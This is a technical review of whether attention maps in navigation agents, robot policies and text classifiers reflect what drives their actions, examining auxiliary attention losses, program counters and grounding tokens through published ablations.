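The attention ratio ranged from 0.41 to 1.03, but corrections did not clearly outperform reversed corrections in any of the five models. They did slightly better in four, so a small benefit is possible. For π0 and QwenGR00T, the ratio averages over queries from every token in the backbone, including words and image patches, so it is a weaker guide to what the action tokens attended to.

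However, the content of the corrections must have changed the robots' movements, mostly for the worse. Across the five models, 10.2% of failures became successes with corrections, compared with 19.7% when the experimenters instead added a neutral sentence of similar length asking the robot to follow the task instruction and succeed. An attention map would not show whether a robot was following a correction or being disturbed by it.

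To check the movements directly, the experimenters compared each robot's path under the correction with its path under the reversed one. If the correction called for a movement to the right, for example, the gripper should have been further to the right than it was under the reversed correction. The gripper was further in the requested direction in 53.5% of episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance.

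The proposed cause is again the single instruction per training episode. The experimenters split the same demonstrations into segments, and a language model wrote a sentence describing the motion in each segment, which they added to the task instruction. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 episodes. After training on them, the five models moved in the requested direction in 84.4% of episodes, compared with 52.7% for control models that had the same kind of training but only the original instructions. The new sentences both changed during the episode and described movements, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

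Moving in the requested direction didn't reliably help the retrained models complete the task. Corrections turned 12.1% of their failures into successes, while new noise alone turned 14.4%. The models also failed to follow other kinds of instruction. When asked to grasp a carrot by its green or its orange end, they chose the requested end in 35.3% of successful episodes, when ignoring the instruction would give about 50%. Words for a direction of motion appeared in 83.5% of the added training sentences, but phrases identifying part of an object by its color appeared in only 0.004%.

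## How do auxiliary losses move attention onto the right words?

Ordinary training on demonstrations penalizes an agent for wrong actions and puts no constraint on its attention weights. Many researchers therefore add an auxiliary loss, an extra objective meant to make the agent keep track of its place in the instruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

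The coefficient $\mu$ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Indirect losses train the agent to predict something that should be easier to predict when it attends to the right words, such as how much of the route it has completed. Direct losses act on the attention weights themselves, usually using labels that match words to moments of the route.

### Predicting progress

In 2019, Ma and colleagues gave an R2R agent a progress monitor, a small component that estimates the remaining distance to the goal. They called the result a self-monitoring agent. The loss is the squared error of the estimate:

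$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\hat p_t - \frac{d_t}{d_0}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, $d_t$ is the agent's distance from the goal, and $d_0$ is that distance at the start. *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2020) notes that the monitor needs the attention weights over the whole instruction to make its estimate. Training can therefore reduce this loss by changing those weights.

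The monitor can work even if the weights don't end up on the right words. Suppose an agent is halfway through a ten-word instruction. If most of its attention is on the fifth and sixth words, the monitor can estimate progress from their position. But it could do just as well if the weight on the first word fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the episode while the weight on the last word rose from 0 to 1. That attention map wouldn't show which words the agent is carrying out.

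Seq2Seq and MOCA, the two household agents that Chiang and colleagues scored, have a progress loss with elapsed time $t/T$ as the label. They also have a sub-goal loss, which trains them to predict what fraction of the task's sub-goals they have completed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subgoal}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\hat g_t - \frac{n_t}{N}\right)^2$$

An agent that has completed $n_t = 2$ of $N = 5$ sub-goals should predict 0.4. Chiang and colleagues retrained Seq2Seq without the losses to test whether either one improves alignment. They measured alignment with the BAS, the fraction of time steps at which the word with the most attention lies in the right sub-instruction.

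| Seq2Seq trained with | BAS, familiar rooms | BAS, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 0.589 | 0.354 |
| Sub-goal loss only | 0.567 | 0.368 |
| Progress loss only | 0.544 | 0.369 |
| Neither | 0.551 | 0.337 |

In familiar rooms, removing auxiliary losses lowers the alignment score by at most 0.045, although the paper says all the changes are below 0.04. Random weights would score 0.294 there, so the agent trained with neither loss keeps 87% of the alignment gain over random weights. In new rooms, removing one loss slightly raised the score. Chiang and colleagues conclude that these losses do little to teach alignment.

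Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks*, changed both the label and the form of the progress loss in their R2R agent, AuxRN. They argue that distance labels are noisy, so they use the fraction of steps taken, $r_t = t/T$, with a cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big[r_t \log \hat p_t + (1-r_t)\log(1-\hat p_t)\Big], \qquad \hat p_t = \sigma(w \cdot z_t)$$

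The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $z_t$ is the attention output, the sum of the word vectors multiplied by their attention weights. AuxRN estimates its progress from this output, not from the weights themselves. Training can reduce the loss by changing the weights, but it can also change the word vectors or how the agent processes images and leave the attention map largely unchanged.

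### Dropping words

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Transformer with Variable-length Memory for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, use an indirect loss that has no progress label. Their agent, MTVM, processes each instruction twice in training, once complete and once with about half the words dropped at random. The consistency loss penalizes differences between the two results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P)$$

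$P$ and $P'$ are the outputs for the complete and the shortened instruction, converted to probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much they differ. The full loss applies this formula once to the encoded words and once to the outputs of the later layers, which combine words, images and memory.

The loss is meant to stop the agent from relying too heavily on the text, so that it learns stronger connections between the words and what it has seen. It could also make each word affect the agent's outputs less. If the outputs barely change when half the words are missing, no single word can matter much, even if its column in the attention map is dark.

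### Where the labels come from

Every demonstration provides progress labels without extra annotation, but someone has to match the text to the route to label the right words at each moment.

In ALFRED, the time spans match each step to an instruction, but only for the expert's run. At step 20 of its own run, an agent may be on a different instruction than the expert was at that step.

Hong and colleagues used grammatical rules to split each R2R instruction into sub-instructions. For example, "Enter the doorway next to the bear head and wait there" becomes two. Crowd workers then followed the route in a simulator and marked where each sub-instruction starts and ends. Instructions have an average of 3.6 sub-instructions, each with about 7.2 words and covering about 2.4 viewpoints. On 300 instructions that people had also split by hand, the automatic splits were close to the manual ones, with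 a similarity score of 0.84 out of 1.

RxR includes a timestamp for every word of its instructions. Annotators described each route aloud while moving along it, then transcribed their own recordings. Ku and colleagues ran speech recognition on the audio to get timestamps and matched these to the transcribed words. Other annotators then followed the recorded instructions, which gives a second set of timings for the same instruction.

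These timings record when someone said or heard a word, which is not always when the word matters. An annotator may describe a doorway across the room before walking to it. Ku and colleagues also found that annotators' progress through the words closely matches their progress along the route. Attention that moves through the instruction at a steady pace would therefore agree with many of these labels.

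In *Landmark-RxR*, He, Huang and colleagues object that single-word timings don't show which words belong together. They had 30 annotators divide the English RxR instructions by hand and mark the end point of each part, which took about 2,700 hours and produced 166,740 sub-instructions. They also dismiss the R2R labels as the product of heuristic rules. That is fair for how the text was divided, but people matched the text to the route. He, Huang and colleagues use their own labels to reward an agent for reaching each landmark, not to supervise its attention.

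### Penalizing weight on the wrong words

The simplest direct loss penalizes attention to words that can't be relevant yet. Ku and colleagues make a list for each step, with $b_{tj} = 1$ if the annotator had already said or heard word $j$ and $b_{tj} = 0$ otherwise. With $s_{tj}$ as the match score before the softmax and $\alpha_{tj}$ as the attention weight, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} = \log\sum_j e^{s_{tj}} - \log\sum_j b_{tj}\,e^{s_{tj}} = -\log\sum_j b_{tj}\,\alpha_{tj}.$$

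The last form shows that the loss depends only on the total weight on permitted words. The loss is 0.51 when that total is 0.60 and 0.05 when it is 0.95.

This supervision is weak because the list only grows. By the last step it usually includes every word, so the loss no longer penalizes any distribution of weights. An agent that attended only to the first word for the whole route would have a loss of zero. The same labels could be used for a stricter loss that also penalizes attention to words the annotator had finished with, but Ku and colleagues did not try one. They applied the loss only while the agent was on the demonstrated route, since the timings mean little elsewhere.

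Hong and colleagues restrict attention instead of penalizing it. Their module computes the softmax over a single sub-instruction, so all other words have a weight of exactly zero. At each step it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the next move will complete the current sub-instruction, and it switches to the following one if $p_t$ is high enough. The shifting loss trains this estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\sum_t \Big[y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

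The label $y_t$ is 1 if the agent is within half a metre of the end of the current stretch of route, and 0 otherwise. The module can move forward only one sub-instruction at a time and can't go back. Fitting it into the self-monitoring agent required removing the progress monitor, because there were no longer any attention weights over the whole instruction.

### Sharpening without labels

*MLANet*, a navigation agent that moves freely through continuous space, has a loss that needs no labels. It attends to whole sub-instructions, each encoded as one vector, as well as to words. Sometimes its attention has several peaks at once, and the peak attention loss is meant to leave only the highest. Let $k^*$ be the sub-instruction with the most attention at step $t$. *MLANet* builds a target with a single peak at $k^*$ and penalizes the squared distance from it:

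$$\beta_{tk} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-(k-k^*)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-(i-k^*)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_t\sum_k (\alpha_{tk}-\beta_{tk})^2$$

$K$ is the number of sub-instructions, and $\sigma$ is now a constant that sets the width of the peak. The preferred value is 0.6.

Suppose the weights on four sub-instructions are 0.10, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.35. The highest is on sub-instruction 2, so the peak loss uses a target of 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.00. Training pushes the weight on sub-instruction 2 up and the weight on sub-instruction 4 down, even if the agent is carrying out sub-instruction 4, because the target comes from the agent's own attention. The peak loss therefore concentrates the attention, but only the action loss can make it more correct. Perhaps for this reason, *MLANet* starts training with the peak loss switched off and gradually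 increases its weight $\mu$ to 0.4.

### Alignment losses based on grammar

*Recursive Visual Imagination and Adaptive Linguistic Grounding for Vision Language Navigation* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from a parser, which sorts the words of an instruction into landmarks, scenes, actions, orientations and others. In "walk past the sofa and take a left into the hallway", the landmark is "sofa" and the scene is "hallway". The agent stores what it has seen in 100 memory cells, and the alignment losses act on the attention between words and cells.

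For every word, the agent finds the memory cell with the strongest attention. The average of these cells, $\bar m_t$, should then indicate which landmarks and scenes matter now. A position loss trains a small network to predict their places in the text from $\bar m_t$. The target for word $j$ is

$$q_{tj} = g_j\,\omega_{tj},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for landmark and scene words and 0 for the rest. The factor $\omega_{tj}$ is a weight that should be higher for words the agent has already carried out. Another small network computes these weights, and a progress loss on the remaining distance trains it.

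A semantic loss compares $\bar m_t$ with the encoded words $x_j$ themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{semantic}} = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{i\in X^+} -\log\frac{\exp(\alpha_+\,\bar m_t\cdot x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha_-\,\bar m_t\cdot x_j/\tau)}$$

$X^+$ is the set of landmark and scene words, and $\alpha_+$, $\alpha_-$ and $\tau$ are constants. The loss is small when the memory average resembles the words in $X^+$ and large when it resembles action or direction words.

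Only $g_j$ comes from outside the model. The agent computes $\omega_{tj}$, so if it misjudges its progress, the position loss trains it on the wrong words. The losses concern attention between words and stored images, which is closer to word-to-image attention than to the action-to-word weights in most maps.

### A program counter for household agents

Chiang and colleagues built a mechanism that uses ALFRED's labels to control which instruction the agent attends to. A processor has a program counter, which stores the position of the command it is executing. They treat each step-by-step instruction as one command and add a soft counter to MOCA, so called because its value need not be a whole number:

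$$c_0 = 0, \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + \sigma(f(h_t))$$

Here $h_t$ is the state of the network that chooses actions, $f$ is a learned linear layer, and $\sigma$ again gives a number between 0 and 1. At each action, the counter moves forward by up to one instruction.

The counter can't decrease, and it increases at least slightly with every action. Over the 50 or so actions of a demonstration, an unwanted increase of 0.02 per action would put it a whole instruction ahead.

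The counter affects attention through a mask. If $p_j$ is the number of the instruction that contains word $j$, counting from 0, the mask and the new attention weight are

$$m_{tj} = \exp(-\lambda\,|p_j - c_t|), \qquad \tilde\alpha_{tj} = m_{tj}\,\alpha_{tj}.$$

The mask reduces attention to an instruction's words more the farther that instruction is from the counter. The model learns the mask's strictness $\lambda$, which can't be negative. At $\lambda = 0$ the mask is 1 everywhere and has no effect, while a very large $\lambda$ blocks everything except the instruction at the counter.

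In an invented example, the instructions are "walk to the sink" (0), "pick up the mug" (1) and "turn to the coffee maker" (2). The agent is picking up the mug, the counter is at 1.2, and $\lambda$ is 2. The word "sink" is in instruction 0, so its distance from the counter is 1.2 and its mask is exp(−2 × 1.2) = 0.09. The table shows the strongest word of each instruction.

| Word | Instruction | Original weight | Mask | New weight |
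|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 0 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| mug | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| coffee | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The word with the highest weight was "sink" and is now "mug", so this time step would change from a miss to a match in the BAS. The formula doesn't rescale the new weights, so they add up to less than 1.

The counter loss compares the counter with its correct value $\bar c_t$, which ALFRED's time spans provide:

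$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\bar c_t - c_t)^2$$

In the example, the correct value is 1 and the squared error is 0.04. Chiang and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.2 and add it to the other losses. The loss trains the counter and doesn't include the attention weights. The mask then applies the counter's position to the attention.

### What the counter changed

The table shows both versions of the BAS and the share of validation tasks completed. The gradient version replaces attention weights with a measure of how sensitive the training loss is to each word.

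| Agent and rooms | BAS from attention | BAS from gradients | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA, familiar | 0.450 | 0.384 | 19.2% |
| With counter, familiar | 0.429 | 0.345 | 16.6% |
| With counter and its loss, familiar | 0.777 | 0.705 | 19.5% |
| With perfect counter, familiar | 0.989 | 0.736 | 6.2% |
| MOCA, new | 0.436 | 0.348 | 3.8% |
| With counter, new | 0.424 | 0.336 | 1.7% |
| With counter and its loss, new | 0.724 | 0.646 | 3.9% |
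| With perfect counter, new | 0.990 | 0.718 | 0.5% |

The counter alone scored slightly below MOCA on alignment and completed fewer tasks. This result supports Chiang and colleagues' expectation that the action loss might be too weak a signal to train a counter. The mechanism does not force the number $c_t$ to correspond to the right instruction, so without labels the mask may favor the wrong words as easily as the right ones.

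With the loss, the strongest word was in the right instruction about three quarters of the time, in both new and familiar rooms. The gradient score rose by about as much, so this large change isn't confined to the attention weights. The maps that Chiang and colleagues print for their one example agree with the scores. The version with the loss concentrates on the current instruction, while the version with only the counter looks much like MOCA.

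Yet the agent completed hardly any more tasks. ALFRED's validation sets contain about 820 episodes each, so the agent completed two or three more tasks in familiar rooms and one more in new rooms. Chiang and colleagues consider this an improvement over MOCA and a confirmation that alignment matters, partly because scores that penalize detours rose somewhat more, from 13.6% to 14.7% in familiar rooms and from 2.0% to 2.3% in new ones.

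The comparison may understate the benefit. The researchers trained their own models for fewer steps than usual because they lacked computing power, and at one point they report MOCA's success rate in new rooms as 3.0%, probably from their own shorter training. Compared with that figure, the counter and its loss would raise success by 0.9 percentage points, or about seven tasks. That would still be a small improvement given that alignment rose from 0.436 to 0.724.

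They also tried splitting the instructions into shorter pieces, at punctuation marks and at the word "and", so "Turn to the right and move towards the range" becomes two commands. The attention score then fell to 0.556 in familiar rooms and 0.501 in new ones. They suggest that errors accumulate when the counter has more commands to get through. The agent still completed 4.1% of tasks in new rooms, the best result of any version, but only by a task or two. A looser mask, which lets the agent look one piece ahead or behind, raised the attention scores to 0.579 and 0.534 but lowered success to 15.7% and 3.4%.

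### Why a perfect counter made the agent worse

In the last version, Chiang and colleagues replaced the learned counter with the correct value at every step. Attention was then almost always in the right instruction. The score isn't exactly 1, presumably because the mask only weakens attention to words in other instructions, so a word with very strong attention can still receive the most. But the agent completed only 6.2% of tasks in familiar rooms, a third of MOCA's result, and 0.5% in new ones.

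Chiang and colleagues don't explain this drop directly, but when discussing the gap between the attention and gradient scores, they suggest that the model may need information that the encoder carries across instruction boundaries. Masking the attention can't remove this information.

The suggestion fits the gap well, but it doesn't explain why the agent with the perfect counter completed fewer tasks. The agent with the learned counter has the same kind of encoder and nearly the same gradient score (0.705), yet it completed three times as many tasks as the agent with the perfect counter. If information from other instructions is essential, the perfect counter must have removed more of it than the learned one did. This could have happened if the mask became much stricter when the counter was always right, but the published results don't include how strict the mask became in each version.

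Another explanation seems at least as likely, though Chiang and colleagues did not test it. The correct values follow the expert's timing. Suppose the expert reaches the sink after 12 actions, but the agent bumps into a table and needs 18. From the 13th action on, a counter timed to the expert favors "pick up the mug", so the agent loses most of its access to "walk to the sink" while still on the way. Every delay makes this worse. The learned counter depends on the state of the action network, which reflects what the agent has seen, so it can stay on the current instruction if the agent is late.

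This would also explain how the agent with the best alignment can have the worst success rate. The BAS measures attention along the expert's route, where a counter timed to the expert is right by definition. But the agent follows its own route when it attempts a task, so the score of 0.989 doesn't show that it attended to the right words in the episodes it failed.

An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by advancing the perfect counter only when the agent has completed an instruction. If success recovered, the timing was the problem. If it stayed near 6%, the agent probably needs words from outside the current instruction or relies too much on a signal that is never wrong in training.

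### Ablations of the other losses

The table lists ablations of the losses above, which compare the same agent trained with and without a given loss. Success rates are for unfamiliar buildings or rooms. Tasks and agents differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Agent and loss | Success without | Success with | Evidence about attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuxRN, progress | 46.4% | 48.6% | Maps summed over many routes |
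| MTVM, consistency | 64.0% | 65.7% | Example maps |
| MLANet, peak attention | 20% | 23% | Three maps, all with the loss |
| 2025 grounding agent, progress and alignment | 53% | 58% | One picture |
| EnvDrop, restricted attention and shifting | 46.6% | 46.7% | Counts of correct and wrong shifts |
| MOCA, counter and its loss | 3.8% | 3.9% | BAS over the validation set |

The evidence that attention moved is weakest for the agents with the clearest gains in success rate. A higher success rate doesn't show that attention moved, because an auxiliary loss may help simply by improving how the network represents its surroundings.

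Zhu and colleagues come closest to showing a general change. They rescaled the attention maps of many routes to the same size and added them up, once for the baseline and once for AuxRN, which also has losses for retelling the route in words, predicting the next turn and judging whether route and instruction match. In both sums, attention moves towards later words as the agent advances, so the agent didn't need the auxiliary losses to learn this. In the last few steps, however, AuxRN concentrates on the first and last positions of the instruction. They attribute this to the encoder, which processes the sentence in both directions and stores a summary of it in those two places. If they are right, the losses moved attention onto a summary of the sentence rather than the words for the current step. The maps also can't show which of the auxiliary losses was responsible.

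Their ablation offers little support for the idea that better progress labels were what helped. With distance labels and squared error, as in the self-monitoring agent, success was 46.6%, practically the baseline. Changing only the label to the fraction of steps gave 46.7%, and changing the squared error to cross-entropy gave 48.6%. In familiar buildings the step labels with squared error did worse than the distance labels, by 54.0% to 57.1%. (The text of the paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

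For MTVM, the loss itself seems to matter, since dropping words at random without it gave only 64.5%. Lin and colleagues also report, based on a few example maps, that the agent attends better to each sub-instruction with the loss and misses the action word at each step without it.

The gain from the peak attention loss is no larger than the differences between its settings. *MLANet* reports success between 19.8% and 21.4% with other peak widths. With a flat target instead of a peak, success is 18.7%, below the 20% without the loss. The choice of 0.6 as the peak width rests partly on results in the same unfamiliar buildings. One printed attention map shows a clean diagonal over 51 steps. In one of the two failures, the agent spends most of the route in a long hallway and attends to "and enter the house" throughout. The loss doesn't penalize this because the attention still forms a single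 sharp peak, even though it is on the wrong words.

In the 2025 agent, the alignment losses depended on the progress loss. All three losses together raised success from 53% to 58%, but the two alignment losses (position and semantic) without the progress loss reached only 54%. This is consistent with the alignment targets being unreliable when the agent misjudges its progress. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with one picture, which shows how the progress module's word weights $\omega_{tj}$ change along a route. It does not show the attention between words and memory.

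Ku and colleagues saw no improvement in navigation from their loss on word attention, and mixed results from a similar loss on image attention. They call the experiment preliminary. Because the loss permits so many patterns of attention, the result is weak evidence about what stricter supervision with the same timings could do.

Hong and colleagues counted how often their module shifted attention at the right moment, and these are the most informative measurements besides the BAS scores. Of their four agents, EnvDrop, which they call Back-Translation, made the largest share of the required shifts, but this was only 1,256 of 6,021, or 21%. It also shifted at 303 steps where the label didn't call for it. In total, it made 0.66 shifts per route over the 2,349 validation instructions, while the labels require 2.6. On most routes, then, the agent must have stopped while its attention was still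 confined to the first or second sub-instruction. Its success rate was the same as with attention over the whole text.

Either the agent got the later sub-instructions by another path, perhaps through the encoder's final state, or it could often find the goal without them. The module did help the three weaker agents, by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, although they made an even smaller share of the required shifts. The benefit may therefore have come from seeing less text at a time rather than the right text.

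Scores based on the same labels could replace the single pictures. The labels cover R2R's validation routes, so BAS could be computed for AuxRN and MTVM with and without their auxiliary losses, then compared with the score of a pointer that moves through the words at a constant speed.

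## Does attention trained by a loss explain the action better?

If a loss rewards attention to the right words, a successfully trained agent's attention map will have high weights on those words. Such a map shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the agent acts on those words.

To see why, write the action as $f(z_t, r_t)$. Here $z_t$ is the output of the trained attention, and $r_t$ is everything that reaches the action by other routes, such as image features or word content that the encoder has copied elsewhere. The total loss is

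$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}\big(f(z_t, r_t)\big) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}(\alpha_t).$$

The second term depends only on the attention weights $\alpha_t$. If $r_t$ is enough to choose the right action, a policy can match the attention labels exactly and still ignore $z_t$. Its loss will be as low as that of a policy that uses $z_t$, so only a separate test can distinguish the two.

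### Text classifiers with trained attention

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, ran an early test of this kind. Their classifier receives a sentence and two things it mentions, and predicts how the first relates to the second. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", socialized medicine is bad for Medicare. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, called the rationale, which in this example is "hurt".

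The attention loss compares the weights $\alpha_j$ with a target $A_j$, which divides the attention equally among the rationale words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \sum_j A_j \log\frac{A_j}{\alpha_j}$$

For a one-word rationale, the loss is 0.69 if that word gets half the attention and 0 if it gets all the attention. With this loss, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, a dataset about who benefits or harms whom. On MPQA, a dataset of opinions in news articles, it rose from 62.4% to 68.7%.

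Zhong and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare attention maps from MPQA. In about 700 judgments, the workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time, preferred the untrained attention 18.0% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

To test whether the maps were also faithful, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and found which replacement lowered the classifier's confidence the most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, starting with the darkest, to reach this most influential word. On GFBF, training the map reduced the count from 8.5 words to 2.0 for correct predictions, and training with only 100 rationales reduced it to 2.1.

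On MPQA, a reader of the trained map would have to check 17.0 words on average to find the most influential one. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the attention. Zhong and colleagues call this worse than chance because they expect 0.5 from a random baseline.

That baseline applies only to a nearly flat map, though. If a map divides its attention almost equally among four of 25 words, a word picked at random will have about 0.90 of the attention above it. The map that scored 0.688 may therefore be no worse than chance, but a map on which the most influential word ranks about 17th is clearly a poor explanation. The main results include no matching figure for untrained attention on MPQA, so they don't show whether the loss made the map more or less faithful there.

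Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference between the datasets comes from the rationales. GFBF rationales average fewer than two words, while MPQA rationales average more than four and include words the classifier may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". They also mention that a model may have a hidden pathway separate from attention. In their classifier, such a pathway would have to run through the encoder, because the final step receives only the attention output.

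### A later test on a transformer

Transformers have many layers, so words can still influence the output through other layers when a loss trains the attention in only one. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer to judge film-review sentences and added a loss on its top-layer attention. They checked whether measures of word importance that the loss had not trained also moved closer to the rationales.

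The table shows how well each measure separates rationale words from other words, where 50 is chance. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through all the layers.

| Measure of word importance | No extra loss | Loss on top-layer attention | Strict loss on rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
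| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The loss on top-layer attention greatly improved that layer's attention map but left the other measures almost unchanged, apart from a small rise in ALTI. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hacked" the loss by changing the top layer's attention while still relying on other words through the lower layers.

The last column comes from a stricter method. It trains attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of all layers, and requires the attention loss to stay close to its lowest possible value:

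$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}(\theta) \le b$$

Every measure now moved towards the rationales, so the model probably did rely on them more. But it also classified worse. Its F1 score on full film reviews, which it had not trained on, fell from 91.0 to 89.6, while the model with the hacked loss scored 93.1. The better classifier had hardly changed which words it relied on, so a rise in performance after adding an attention loss is weak evidence that a model uses the highlighted words.

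The study covers one pretrained model and one kind of task, and the other measures are only estimates of influence. Two studies with different methods give similar reasons for caution. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) finds that supervision can make attention more plausible without reducing accuracy. *REFER* (2023), which trains a model to extract rationales, finds no clear relationship between the number of human rationales used in training and the faithfulness of the extracted ones.

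Chiang and colleagues' program counter did better on an independent measure, the gradient score, which rose along with the attention score. However, the agent with the perfect counter completed the fewest tasks.

### A token trained to point at the named object

Li and colleagues, who switched instructions between two identical bowls, built versions of π0.5 that allow a more direct test of whether trained attention affects the action. They added a grounding token that attends to the instruction and both camera images. A loss trains some of the token's attention heads to match a small bright spot centred on the named object in the main camera image, so the trained attention is to the image rather than to the instruction words.

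The token can affect the actions in two ways. The action expert can attend to it like any other token. An attention bias also adds the token's image map to the expert's match scores, which steers the expert's attention towards the same patches.

In the main version, the instruction can affect the actions only through the grounding token, because neither the image tokens nor the action expert can attend to the instruction. In a second version, the action expert can also attend to the instruction directly. Li and colleagues trained both versions on episodes in which the instruction changes partway through. They compared them with plain imitation, a version of π0.5 trained on the same episodes without the token.

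At all 100 measured moments when the instruction changed, the token's most attended patch was on or next to the named bowl, compared with 3% expected by chance. For the best heads at the instruction's position, the rate was 22% in the original π0.5 and 31% or 42% after plain imitation, depending on the training run.

The next table shows what happened in development trials when they interfered with the token at the moment of the switch.

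| Routes from instruction to actions | Change at the switch | New task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Token only | None | 95.0% |
| Token only | Attention bias removed | 95.0% |
| Token only | Token hidden from the expert | 0.0% |
| Token and words | Token and bias switched off | 93.8% |
| Token and words | New instruction for the token, old words for the expert | 0.0% |

When the token was the only route, the policy depended on it completely. In two later versions trained on revised demonstrations, hiding the token lowered success from 96.2% to 20.0% and from 91.2% to 5.0%. All the remaining successes were switches to the cabinet bowl, which Li and colleagues attribute to a default preference for that bowl.

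Hiding the token may also disrupt the expert, as with any knockout, so the ordinary switches are better evidence. In this version, a new instruction can change the actions only through the token, so the 95.0% in the first row shows that the token can redirect the arm.

When the expert could also attend to the words, the policy did not use the token. In the last row, the token had the new instruction and the expert had the old words, and the arm went to the old bowl in every trial. Yet the token's attention was on the named bowl at all 100 test moments. The token's maps pointed to the bowl equally accurately in both versions, so they don't show that one policy relied entirely on the token and the other did not use it.

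### The token and its map

Even the token-only results show only that the token matters, not that its attention map does. The token attends to the instruction as well as the image, so its vector may contain the word "cabinet" along with the location of the cabinet bowl. The attention bias is the only part that passes the map to the expert, and removing it changed nothing. A direct test would keep the instruction the same, force the token's trained heads to attend to the other bowl, and check whether the arm moves to that bowl.

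A third version is closer to this test because it keeps only the attention bias. It followed 81.2% of switches made before the grasp, and the token-only version trained on the same data followed 89.4%. When Li and colleagues removed the bias from the third version, it failed every switch to the stove bowl. So a map can steer the arm when the policy receives the instruction no other way, but the same bias was unnecessary when the expert could attend to the token.

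Perfect pointing also did not make the robot much more successful. In the first comparison over two training runs, the token-only version followed 90.9% of switches before the grasp, and plain imitation followed 88.8%. With switches after the grasp included, the difference is still too small to rule out chance. With the revised demonstrations, the gap grew to 92.1% against 85.2%, but much of the increase came from plain imitation getting worse.

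The map also explains little about the remaining failures. In many of them, the robot had straightened its elbow to the joint's limit while carrying out the old task and couldn't recover in time. The token's attention was still on the new bowl while the arm was stuck.

In π0, the token also pointed at the right bowl every time, but the policy followed only 46.2% of switches before the grasp, compared with 62.5% for plain imitation. With revised demonstrations it reached 55.9%, while plain imitation stayed at 62.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how π0's action expert uses the token. An accurate map shows that information about the target is available at one point in the network, but later layers may still use it badly or not at all.

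None of these results shows that training action-to-word attention would make it faithful. The token-only version has the strongest evidence of causal use, but its action tokens can't attend to the instruction words, so it has no action-to-word map.

### When wrong targets work as well

An attention loss can also improve performance for reasons unrelated to where it directs attention. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, using HINT and SCR. These two methods train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. Both act on gradients instead of attention weights, but they too can improve performance for reasons unrelated to the regions they emphasize.

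The test used VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. Most yes/no questions have the answer "no" in training and "yes" in testing, so a model that relies on the question alone does badly. Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with human targets and with three kinds of wrong target. The irrelevant targets reversed the human scores, so the least relevant regions became the most important. The other two kinds were random, one fixed and one redrawn in every pass through the data.

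| Targets | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The wrong targets worked as well as the human ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning the extra loss kept the models from fitting the training data too closely. The models did worse on the training questions and so relied less on the usual answers. With HINT and human targets, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and validation, the same method lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

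They confirmed the explanation with a loss that contains no information about the image and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9% when applied to just 1% of the training data.

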